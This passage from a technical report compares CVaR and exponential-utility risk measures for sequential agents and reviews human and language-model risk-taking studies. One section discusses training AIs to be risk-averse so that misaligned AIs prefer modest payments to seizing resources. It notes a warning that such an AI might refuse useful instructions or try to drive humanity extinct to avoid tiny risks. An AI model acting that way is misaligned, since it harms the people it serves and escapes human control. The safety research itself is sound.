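Each application of CVaR can multiply the weight of an unlucky event by up to 1/α. After k steps, the weight of an unlucky sequence can grow by up to 1/α multiplied by itself k times. Nested CVaR at level α is therefore never lower than static CVaR at level αᵏ, but it can be as low as that:

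| α at each step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |

An agent that appears to guard against the worst 10% of outcomes may in fact be guarding against one outcome in ten billion.

Gagne and Dayan extend their two-stage tree to show the effect. At the start, the agent can now take a sure −4 instead of entering the tree. If it enters and has a setback, either action at the second decision has a 10% chance of leading to a further state. From there, the agent has a 10% chance of reaching another state, where it has a 10% chance of ending at −5. In all other cases, these extra states return 0.

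The −5 has a probability of 0.1% after the setback but only 0.01% from the start, because the setback happens 10% of the time. The nested agent at α = 0.1 works backwards. The worst tenth of outcomes in the last state is −5, so that state is worth −5. The state before it has a 10% chance of leading there, so it is also worth −5, and the same step repeats back to the start. Entering the tree is therefore worth −5, so the agent takes the sure −4.

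If the agent entered and took the safe action after a setback, its average return would be about 1.8. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 would be −0.005, so a precommitted agent would give little weight to the possible loss of 5. The nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

This can happen without any rare disaster. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, each stage pays 1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. The table gives the value of a series of such stages at α = 0.15:

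| Stages | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.13 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.61 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.25 | −1.33 |

Static CVaR rises with the number of stages because gains in some stages usually offset losses in others. Nested CVaR falls by a third of a point with each stage. With 100 stages, static CVaR would be about 70, but the nested agent would accept a sure loss of up to 33 to avoid playing. This difference occurs at any α below 0.2, where a single stage has a negative CVaR. Above 0.2, additional stages raise the nested value too.

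Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme risk aversion in people could come from viewing a problem as a long series of steps and judging the risk of each one unfavourably. If so, encouraging people to consider the whole distribution of outcomes at once should make them less cautious.

For a software agent, the number of steps is often an arbitrary choice. Suppose a day's trading result follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. At α = 0.1, its static CVaR is about −17.5. If the agent reviews its position at four equal intervals with independent results, instead of once, the nested CVaR is about −35. With 100 intervals it is about −175, ten times the static value, even though the trading is the same.

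Raising α can offset this, but it also makes the agent less cautious about dangers that strike in a single step. Over ten steps, a nested agent with α = 0.74 is never more cautious than static CVaR at 0.05, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. But that agent treats a 1% chance of disaster in a single step as about 1.35%, whereas static CVaR at 0.05 treats it as 20%. No single α makes the nested agent weigh both sudden and gradual dangers as static CVaR does.

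### A score that depends on when news arrives

Suppose an agent faces a 1% chance of losing 100 and can do nothing about it. If it learns the result all at once, its nested CVaR at α = 0.1 is −10. Now suppose it learns in two stages, with a 10% chance of a warning and then, after a warning, a 10% chance of the loss. The overall probability of the loss is still 1%, but the nested CVaR is now −100 both after a warning and at the start.

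The agent would therefore pay up to 90 to avoid receiving the warning. If it could act on the warning, it would have to weigh that benefit against the disadvantage of hearing bad news in stages.

Static CVaR is −10 either way because it is law-invariant, which *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) defines as giving the same score to any two prospects with the same distribution. Nested CVaR does not have this property, even though each of its steps does. It can therefore be consistent without contradicting the earlier result that reapplying a law-invariant coherent measure to the remaining return is consistent only for the mean and the worst case.

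The loss of law invariance makes the agent harder to oversee. Someone with a record of 10,000 episode returns can estimate static CVaR by averaging the worst ones. To estimate nested CVaR, they would also need to know what the agent could have learned at every step, and with what probability. Shapiro writes that it is generally quite difficult to write the combined measure explicitly. Iancu and colleagues add that the combined measure has no immediate relation to the measure used at each step, even when that is the same familiar one throughout. The managers they spoke to suspected that such assessments would be "overly conservative".

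### Three agents beside a lava pit

In Gagne and Dayan's lava grid, described earlier, all three agents can head right for the goal or left to quit. Each move right has an 8% chance of making the agent slip down a row towards the lava, and each move left has a 4% chance. At α = 0.18, Gagne and Dayan found these policies:

| Agent | In the top row | After slipping down |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | heads for the goal | still heads for the goal, even beside the lava |
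| Re-evaluating | heads for the goal | turns back to quit |
| Nested | quits | – |

The re-evaluating agent sets out for the goal because falling into the lava from the top row takes three slips. After one slip, the lava is closer, so the agent changes direction. The precommitted agent keeps going because it maximises the mean in every square.

The nested agent reacts to the lava before it has slipped even once. At α = 0.18, it treats an 8% chance of slipping as a 44% chance, because slipping is the worse result and 0.08/0.18 is about 0.44. Slipping on three consecutive moves to the right has a true probability of about 0.05%, but the nested agent gives it a weight of nearly 9%.

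The difference between the agents depends on α. At low α all three quit, and at high α all three head for the goal from every square. In Gagne and Dayan's other grid, where the route leads around a lava pit, the nested agent climbs straight to the far edge before crossing, while the other two keep closer to the pit. The agents can therefore differ sharply at the same α, but these simulations don't show which would do best if a designer chose a suitable α for each.

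### When the nested agent is bolder

Nested CVaR is the most cautious of the three in these examples, but not in every situation. When Gagne and Dayan varied α in the lava grid, the results depended on the agent's position. In two squares further from the lava, the nested agent needed the highest α before it would head for the goal. In a square next to the lava, however, it headed for the goal at lower levels of α than the re-evaluating agent did.

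The earlier example in which a run has a 5% chance of ending at each step suggests why. With a reward of 1 at the end and α = 0.1, the values are:

| Steps to the reward | True chance of reaching it | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 86% | 0 | 0.125 |

With three steps, more than 10% of episodes end in failure, so the worst tenth are all failures and static CVaR is 0. The nested agent treats the chance of failure as 50% at each step, which still leaves a one in eight chance of success. Gagne and Dayan point out that this is equivalent to ordinary discounting at a constant but steeper rate. Discounting at a constant rate is consistent over time, which helps explain why nested choices are too.

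One unlucky step is enough to cause failure here, whereas the −5 in the extended tree required four in a row. Nesting exaggerates disasters that need a run of bad luck. When any single unlucky step can cause the disaster, static CVaR can be more pessimistic, because it combines the chances of failure at all the steps in one tail.

The balloon task has the same structure, because a single burst wipes out everything the agent has earned in that trial. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, simulated agents that know the chance of bursting, which is the same for every pump. The precommitted agent was more conservative than the nested one at every α below 1.

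Suppose the balloon bursts with probability 10% on each pump, each successful pump adds 1 and α = 0.55. The value of planning to stop after a given number of pumps is then:

| Planned pumps | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.80 |

The precommitted agent stops after three pumps and the nested agent after five. Because each successful pump is good news, the precommitted agent's level falls from 0.55 to 0.5 after one pump and to about 0.44 after two. It therefore treats the 10% chance of bursting as 18% on the first pump, 20% on the second and 22.5% on the third, while the nested agent treats it as 18% every time.

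Sui and colleagues also simulated precommitted agents that face five balloons in a row and must learn how easily the balloons burst, but left nested agents in that version for later work. The single-balloon result still shows that switching from static to nested CVaR at the same α doesn't always make an agent more cautious, and can make it less cautious in a task where one mistake ends everything.

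### Looking for a middle way

Since neither measure is always the more cautious, Iancu and colleagues asked which consistent measures do stay on one side of static CVaR. They considered measures that use CVaR at some steps and either the mean or the worst case at others. The position from Artzner and colleagues described earlier illustrates their results. At α = 0.01, its CVaR will be 1 tomorrow in either of two equally likely states, but its static CVaR today is only 0.625. Consistent measures give these values:

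| Measure applied to tomorrow's states | Measure applied to payouts within each state | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | mean | 9.79 |
| mean | CVaR | 1 |
| CVaR | CVaR | 1 |
| worst case | CVaR | 1 |
| CVaR | worst case | 0 |

Replacing CVaR with the mean at either step always gives a value at least as high as static CVaR. To guarantee a value at least as low, the designer must use the worst case at the end. Using it only at the beginning doesn't guarantee this, as the fourth row shows. The third row is ordinary nested CVaR, which is again less cautious than static CVaR.

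Iancu and colleagues then looked for the consistent measure closest to a given static one. They show that calculating how close a measure comes is computationally hard in general, but easier for CVaR. The tightest consistent measure that is never less cautious than static CVaR is a nested CVaR that becomes more cautious at later steps. A designer could use it as a safe substitute for static CVaR, though it would add caution to an objective that many people already find too cautious when nested.

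Berend Roorda and Johannes Schumacher took another approach in 2007, proposing weaker consistency conditions, partly to avoid the compounding. Such a condition applies only when a position is sure to be acceptable tomorrow or sure to be unacceptable tomorrow, and it requires the same judgment today.

Static CVaR meets half of this condition. If a position is acceptable when its CVaR is at least 0.9, the position above is unacceptable today but sure to be acceptable tomorrow. A position that is sure to be unacceptable tomorrow can't be acceptable today, because static CVaR today is never higher than the average of tomorrow's CVaRs. So static CVaR can conflict with a certain verdict tomorrow only by being too pessimistic today.

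A measure that met both halves would remove this conflict without compounding risk at every step. But the condition doesn't apply to most pairs of prospects, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that an agent will carry out its plan. Gérard and colleagues prove an equivalence that limits any such compromise, because it implies that a measure without the nested form will sometimes give different scores today to two prospects that are sure to have equal scores tomorrow.

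Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, start from a policy rather than a risk measure. For each step, they construct a risk measure under which that policy stays optimal to the end. They compare the policy with each alternative only in the cases where it does at least as well, so it never comes out worse. This requires only that such cases have a positive probability at every step, so that no alternative is certain to be better.

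That requirement is so weak that the construction can be used to justify opposite policies, each consistent under the measures built for it. In the two-stage tree, if the given policy is to gamble after the setback, the comparison uses only the cases where the gamble pays 1. If the given policy is to take the sure 0, the comparison uses only the cases where the gamble would have paid −2.

Shapiro and Li note that their measures depend on the given policy and are not law-invariant. The construction shows that a precommitted agent's plan can be called consistent in a formal sense, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether the agent should gamble after a setback. To decide that, the designer has to choose the risk measure before knowing which policy will be optimal under it.

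## Exponential utility: risk aversion that ignores past losses

Nested CVaR stops past losses from affecting an agent's choices, but its score depends on how many steps a danger takes to unfold. Exponential utility does the first without the second. The agent scores a return x as −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more risk aversion, and maximises the mean score. If it has already collected w and the return still to come is X, then:

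E[−exp(−a(w + X))] = exp(−aw) × E[−exp(−aX)]

The factor exp(−aw) is positive and the same for every option, so it can't change which one is best.

Suppose a = 0.05 and the agent is offered the coin flip between −10 and +12. The agent minimizes the mean of exp(−aX), which is 1 for a sure 0 and 1.10 for the flip, so it refuses. After a loss of 20, both means grow by the same factor, to 2.72 and 2.99, so the agent still refuses. With a below about 0.017, it would accept the flip regardless of past wins or losses.

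As with the re-evaluating and nested agents, past losses can still affect the agent's choices if they change what can happen next, for example when the environment imposes a loss floor.

### The same score in one step or many

The entropic risk measure converts the mean utility back into units of return:

value of X = −(1/a) × ln E[exp(−aX)]

This is the sure amount that the agent considers just as good as X. It approaches the mean as a approaches 0, and the worst case as a grows.

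In the two-stage tree, the agent chooses after a setback between a sure 0 and a gamble that usually pays 1 but sometimes −2. The values are:

| a | Gamble, valued after the setback | Whole tree, planning to gamble | Whole tree, planning to take the sure 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| 1 | −0.07 | 1.47 | 1.51 |

The agent plans to gamble at a = 0.5 and to take the sure 0 at a = 1, and it follows its plan in both cases. The probability of the setback doesn't affect either choice, because the lucky branch adds the same amount to the mean utility of both plans. By contrast, a precommitted CVaR agent at α = 0.1 switches plans when that probability passes one third.

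The agent gets the same values if it works backwards. At a = 1, it can replace the gamble with a sure −0.07 and then value the first step, which again gives 1.47. The values match because the exponential used to value the first step cancels the logarithm used to value the gamble.

The timing of news therefore doesn't affect the entropic value, although it does affect nested CVaR. With a = 0.01, a 1% chance of losing 100 has an entropic value of −1.70 whether or not a warning comes first. Reviewing a trading position more often doesn't change its entropic value either.

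### Why there are so few alternatives

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that only the entropic family combines these properties. Their theorem covers bounded returns and assumes that each step brings new randomness, rich enough to produce any distribution. The agent has a measure for each point in time, which must give a sure zero a score of zero, never penalise a better outcome, and satisfy translation invariance. The other conditions are:

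- Today's score depends only on the distribution of returns.
- Scoring tomorrow's scores gives the same result as scoring the returns directly.
- A position that might lose something and can't gain anything scores below zero.

Any measure that meets all of these conditions is entropic, with the same a at every step. The mean and the worst case are the limits at a = 0 and a = ∞. Negative values of a also meet the conditions and describe an agent that likes risk. The last condition rules out an agent that looks only at the best case.

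The proof starts from tiny coin flips. The agent requires some small payment to accept a flip, and because its scores depend only on distributions, it requires the same payment tomorrow as today. A sequence of many such flips, stopped at suitable points, can approximate any bounded distribution of returns. Consistency then fixes the value of the whole sequence, so the payment the agent requires for tiny flips determines how it values any bounded distribution.

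Translation invariance restricts the agent to exponential utility. Kupper and Schachermayer also show that without it, and under slightly different technical conditions, the agent can maximise the mean of any continuous, strictly increasing utility function. This helps explain why Bäuerle and Ott's fixed threshold works. Minimising the shortfall below a fixed amount also means maximising an expected utility, although the theorem doesn't quite cover that utility because it is flat above the threshold rather than strictly increasing.

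For CVaR at levels strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that an agent that ignores sure past gains and losses can't both judge plans by their return distributions alone and be time-consistent. An agent using static CVaR does the first, and one using nested CVaR does the second. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) goes further and describes the entropic measure as the only one that allows dynamic programming, which is too strong as a general statement because nested CVaR allows it too.

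### The proposal to train AIs this way

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs towards exponential utility over resources such as money and computing power. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The aim is for an AI with unintended goals to prefer modest, likely payments to a gamble on seizing far more. The running example uses a risk-aversion coefficient of a = 0.01 per dollar.

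One reason for choosing CARA is that the AI's wealth doesn't affect its choices, so the AI won't become bolder as it grows richer. The same property prevents it from becoming bolder after losing money, which is the main concern with static CVaR.

Choices also don't depend on background risk, because adding an independent random gain or loss Y to every option multiplies each option's mean utility by the same factor, E[exp(−aY)]. A trainer can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' resources as its own. Thornley and MacAskill point out that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property.

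They also argue that a reflective AI would have little reason to abandon CARA. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so a trader can't exploit it with the usual money pumps, which are sequences of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. They contrast this with rank-dependent theories, which weight each outcome by its rank from worst to best. CVaR, one such theory, gives the worst α share of outcomes a weight of 1/α and the rest no weight.

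Rank-dependent theories violate the independence axiom of expected utility. The axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same. In the two-stage tree, an agent maximizing CVaR at α = 0.1 prefers the sure 0 to the gamble, but prefers a 10% chance of the gamble to a 10% chance of the sure 0 when the other 90% yields 2.

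A money pump works only on a naive CVaR agent, as in the earlier example of the trader, which weakens the money-pump argument against CVaR. A better reason to prefer CARA seems to be that its choices don't depend on wealth or background risk. Even a clever CVaR agent that precommits lacks this independence.

Many risk-averse agents refuse a favourable bet once but accept a long series of such bets. Another common objection to risk aversion is that these agents might therefore reason their way towards risk neutrality. This doesn't apply to a CARA agent, because the entropic value of independent bets is the sum of their separate values, so an agent that dislikes each bet also dislikes the whole series.

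Ignoring past losses makes the agent's preferences stable, but not obviously sensible. At a = 0.05, the agent values the flip between −10 and +12 at about −1.88, so it values 10,000 flips at about −18,800. It would pay to avoid them even though their mean is +10,000 and the chance of losing money overall is less than one in a billion billion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such preferences "seem unwise to us", but reply that an AI's attitude to risk need not seem sensible to people.

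### The importance of scale

Unlike CVaR's level α, which is a share, the coefficient a depends on the units of the return. The table gives the sure sum that each agent considers as good as an even chance of a prize or nothing:

| Prize | Exponential utility, a = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.88 | $3.75 |
| $100 | $38 | $37.50 |
| $1,000 | $69 | $375 |
| $1,000,000 | $69 | $375,000 |

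The exponential agent is almost risk-neutral about the $10 prize, but beyond $1,000 a larger prize adds almost no utility. Thornley and MacAskill want this upper limit on utility because without it a large enough prize could justify any gamble. Choosing a still needs care, because if it is too high, an AI may prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a 51% chance of a much larger payment for good behaviour.

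In reinforcement learning, the scale of the reward is often arbitrary, yet it changes how risk-averse exponential utility is for a given a. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives the example of a journey that takes 10 minutes with probability 90%, and otherwise anything from 20 to 80 minutes, for an average of 14. With a = 1, a traveller who measures time in minutes considers this as bad as a journey that always takes 73.6 minutes, while one who measures in hours considers it as bad as one that always takes about 16 minutes.

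Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, address this with entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which starts from a share α, as CVaR does:

EVaR(X) = max over a of { entropic value of X at a + ln(α)/a }

EVaR scales with the stakes and is never higher than CVaR at the same α. It isn't time-consistent, but an agent can choose the best a at the start and then follow the corresponding exponential policy. Without discounting, such an agent keeps the same attitude to risk however much it loses, unlike a precommitted CVaR agent.

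### Extreme losses and discounting

Exponential utility penalizes spread across all outcomes, not only in the tail. In the report's first example, splitting the return of 10 into 5 and 15 leaves CVaR at α = 0.2 unchanged but lowers the entropic value at a = 0.1 from 1.93 to 1.76. An agent maximizing the entropic value will therefore give up some average return to reduce spread among good outcomes.

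Under exponential utility, the weight on a bad outcome grows exponentially with the size of the loss, without limit, whereas CVaR at α = 0.05 multiplies the weight of a rare disaster by at most 20. Thornley and MacAskill show that an agent with a = 0.01 would give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one in 100 million chance of losing 2,000. They warn that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse useful instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something worse. They therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare.

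The entropic value doesn't exist for some risks. As *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) explains, estimating it reliably requires the exponential of the losses to have a finite mean, with some margin. If losses ten times as large are always only a hundred times rarer, that mean is infinite for every positive a. All options with such losses then score minus infinity, so the agent can't rank them. CVaR can still rank them because it requires only a finite average loss.

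Even when the value exists, estimates from samples tend to be too optimistic. A million simulated episodes will probably not include a one-in-100-million disaster, even though that disaster may dominate the true value.

Discounting causes a different problem. Hau and colleagues show that an agent that applies exponential utility to the discounted return must use a risk-aversion coefficient of aγᵗ after t steps. With γ = 0.9, its aversion to risk in the remaining return falls to about a tenth of its original level after 22 steps. The agent becomes almost risk-neutral as time passes, whether it has won or lost.

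If the agent instead recalculates with the same a, its preferences can reverse. Osogami compares a 30% chance of having to pay $1,000 in one year with a 10% chance of having to pay $2,000 in two years. With a = 0.001 per dollar and γ = 0.92 a year, the agent considers the first as bad as losing $373 today and the second as bad as losing $367, so it prefers the second. Just before the first year ends, having learned nothing new, it considers them as bad as losing nearly $416 and $425 immediately, so it prefers the first.

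An agent can avoid the reversal by following the declining coefficient, but then its policy must depend on the date, as *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, suggest dropping discounting where possible. They prove that when every episode eventually ends, a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

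### From small stakes to enormous ones

Language models don't behave like CARA agents by default. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models give up to avoid risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% when the expected value was $10 and about 15% when it was $10 million, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 would also give up about 5% on an even chance of $20 or nothing, but it would give up nearly all of an expected value of $10 million.

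Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize vast resources, so its caution has to carry over from smaller choices. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. They counted how often it chose a safe option, labelled "Cooperate", that a CARA agent would choose:

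| Training method | Safe choices at enormous stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. The carry-over is substantial, but even the best methods left about 30% of choices unsafe. They conclude that the carry-over is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard.

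A safe choice doesn't prove that a model has learned exponential utility, either. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) includes one of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions. The first option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000. Both otherwise lose $70,000. At a = 0.01, the possible loss matters so much that the CARA agent picks the option less likely to lose, giving up about $665,000 in expected value. A model that always picks the likelier win would also pass this question, even if it hadn't learned the right degree of risk aversion.

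Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the attitude more broadly. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if they were always given one of these descriptions. They then changed the format of the test, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task or giving probabilities in words instead of numbers. The best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained with the earlier methods. On the Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better.

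The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its degree of risk aversion, and all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Besides being cautious at high stakes, a CARA agent must make the same choice after a heavy loss as after a win, and the rate of safe choices doesn't measure that.

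## Risk-taking after losses in people and language models

Heavy losses make a precommitted CVaR agent risk-neutral, but they don't by themselves affect the other CVaR agents or an agent with exponential utility. People often plan to stop after a loss and then keep betting, which none of these objectives predicts.

### Getting back to even

In a 1990 paper, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson asked people whether they would accept a bet after winning or losing money. According to the blog post *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), most people who were $30 ahead accepted a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $9, while 60% of those who were $30 behind refused it.

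Winning that bet would still have left the losers $21 down. Thaler and Johnson found that people do take more risk after a loss if a win would bring them back to even, a pattern known as the break-even effect. A precommitted CVaR agent $30 short of its threshold would be indifferent to the $9 bet, because it values every dollar up to the threshold equally. Someone who cares especially about breaking even has a target, which can make a bet attractive even if it loses money on average.

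The usual explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the amount they started with. Losses hurt more than equal gains please. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which economists call diminishing sensitivity. People also give unlikely outcomes too much weight.

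Diminishing sensitivity creates a preference for risk after losses. Suppose the pain of a loss is proportional to the square root of its size, and someone who is down 10 can bet another 10 on a fair coin toss. Being down 20 hurts only about 1.4 times as much as being down 10, so an even chance of being down 20 or back at 0 hurts less on average than staying down 10. A precommitted CVaR agent that needed 10 more would be indifferent to the toss.

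### Planning to stop, then carrying on

The best evidence on plans comes from *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), a study of 187,521 customers of an online broker. Most of the trades were bets on exchange rates with borrowed money. When opening a position, every trader had to set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically. Traders could change these limits later or close the position themselves.

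Among the traders, 46% most often planned to exit at a smaller loss than gain, 32% most often planned the reverse, and the rest usually kept the broker's default of equal limits. The first plan resembles Forsyth and Vetzal's CVaR-based investment strategy, which also cuts losses and lets gains run.

Traders often didn't follow these plans. They most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing, and sold before it reached the gain limit when it was winning. After adjusting for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit.

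Traders might have changed their minds because they learned something about the market, although the median position lasted only 3.6 hours. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which everyone knew the odds. In the main one, 295 people could bet 50 cents on a fair coin toss. One group could bet once. A second group received $13 and could bet up to 26 times, stopping whenever they liked. A third group could do the same but first had to choose a total gain and a total loss at which they would have to stop.

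Of those in the third group who chose to bet, 84% set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. The average limits were a loss of $4.20 and a gain of $7.99. People in the second group, who were free to decide as they went, were instead over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first toss than after winning it. The limits in the third group would have produced a loss 49% of the time and a gain 40% of the time. The second group's actual choices produced a loss 36% of the time and a gain 48% of the time, but with occasional large losses.

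People depart from their plans in the opposite direction to a re-evaluating CVaR agent. After a setback, people gamble when they had planned to decline, while the agent in the two-stage tree declines a gamble it had planned to take. After good luck, people take less risk than they planned, while the agent can take more.

CVaR doesn't explain why people started betting, either. Every toss was fair, so every plan had a mean of zero, and any plan with any betting had a negative CVaR at every α below 1. All three kinds of CVaR agent would have kept the money, as would an agent with exponential utility. Yet in the group with binding limits, 94 of the 99 people chose to bet. The $13 they had just received may have encouraged them, since fewer people bet in versions of the experiment that did not present the money as theirs to invest. But people were still more willing to start a series of tosses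 than to accept a single one.

Different parts of prospect theory explain the plan and the departure from it. Suppose someone can bet 10 on each of two fair coin tosses, and plans to take the second bet only after winning the first. The plan gives a 25% chance of winning 20, a 25% chance of breaking even and a 50% chance of losing 10. A person who gives too much weight to the 25% chance of winning 20 may find this plan attractive, even if they would turn down a single bet.

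After the first toss, no unlikely large prize remains to overweight. For someone who won, diminishing sensitivity favours keeping a sure 10 over an even chance of 20 or 0. For someone who lost, it favours an even chance of being down 20 or back at 0 over staying down 10. Heimer and colleagues show that neither overweighting unlikely outcomes nor diminishing sensitivity alone produces the whole pattern.

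Some people seem to anticipate the problem. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting if they could bind themselves to their limits. But in a separate experiment, people were just as willing to start when they knew they could override their limits, and 81% of those who reached a limit then kept going.

It is less obvious whether the plan or the later choice reflects what people really want. Heimer and colleagues asked another 160 people, after the first toss, to state the most they were willing to win or lose in total. Thinking about the total made people cautious about losses again, and they set gain limits about three times as large as their loss limits. This supports treating the original plan as the better guide to what people want, but it also shows how much the answer depends on the way the question is asked.

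### When a loss is final

Other studies have found that people become more cautious after losing. Imas (2016) argues in *The Realization Effect* that the difference depends on whether a loss is still on paper or has been realised, meaning that the money has changed hands.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Participants received €8 in an envelope and could bet up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die. A bet paid seven times the stake if their number came up. After the third roll, half of the participants settled up, with those who had lost taking the money out of the envelope and handing it over. The other half only saw their results on a screen. The table shows how people who had lost all three bets changed their stake for the fourth:

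| | Loss on paper | Loss realised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | +0.23 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| Replication | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The replication supports the claim that paying their losses makes people more cautious, but it found almost no increase in betting after paper losses, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The increase in the original study doesn't show that people sought risk either, because the bet returned an average profit of about 17%, and a risk-averse person might bet more after becoming slightly less risk-averse.

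The type of bet also matters. Merkle and colleagues found no reliable effect of settling up when they replaced the long shot with an even bet, or with one that usually won a little but sometimes lost a lot. In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, Nielsen (2019) also studied this last kind of bet and found that people took less risk after a loss, whether or not it was realised. Heimer and colleagues did find loss-chasing with even bets, but their participants could play 26 rounds instead of four, so they had many more chances to recover.

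Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* reports that experienced players became less cautious after losing a big pot, even though the money was already gone. But *Fully Closed* reports that investors forced to sell a fund reinvested an average of 83% of the proceeds after a gain and only 40% after a loss.

A CVaR agent treats a paper loss and a paid loss the same way, because the return it needs is the same. Gagne and Dayan suggest that people might hold to an earlier commitment while past results still seem reversible, and re-evaluate risk from scratch once the results seem final. Settling a loss would then turn a precommitted agent into a re-evaluating one.

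### Signs of CVaR in a two-step task

Gagne and Dayan's data can't be used to test that suggestion, but they contain signs of CVaR-like caution. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a common psychological task with 200 trials. In each trial, a person first picks one of two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own pair of coloured squares, but 30% of the time it leads to the other symbol's pair. The person then picks one of the two squares and either gets a reward or doesn't. The chance of a reward drifts over time, so people have to keep learning.

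Gagne and Dayan compared a model in which people care only about the mean with a CVaR model in which each person has their own α. The CVaR model fitted 40.2% of people better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The improvement was small on average but substantial for many of these people, and many had an estimated α below 0.2.

In earlier analyses, researchers mistook some of this caution for stubbornness or slow learning. Someone who keeps picking a familiar square after it stops giving rewards may be avoiding the others because they know less about them. In one simulation, a risk-neutral chooser switched to an unfamiliar option on the tenth trial, while the most cautious chooser saw the same results and switched on the thirteenth.

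This analysis used the re-evaluating form of CVaR, but the precommitted and nested forms gave equivalent results because the task is too simple to separate them. Each trial has only two choices, and any reward comes only at the end, so nobody can incur a loss between the two choices. Gagne and Dayan propose using longer tasks, such as their lava grid, and letting people buy insurance against a slip before they start. Researchers could then compare how much people pay for insurance with what they do after slipping.

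### Language models at a slot machine

Language models can also bet more after losing. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the stake with probability 30%, so each bet lost 10% on average. A model could stop at any time. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose a bet between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each type. The table shows how often it lost everything:

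| Model | Fixed $10 bets | Chooses its own bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% |

These models are small and old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because a model that can bet $100 can lose everything in one bet.

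After a loss, models that chose their own bets increased the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58%. This figure exaggerates loss-chasing. If a model with $100 loses a $10 bet and bets $10 again, the share rises by 11%. Lee and colleagues also counted every decrease as zero, so even random bets would produce an average increase. The share also rose by 28% after wins, so only part of the increase is specific to losses.

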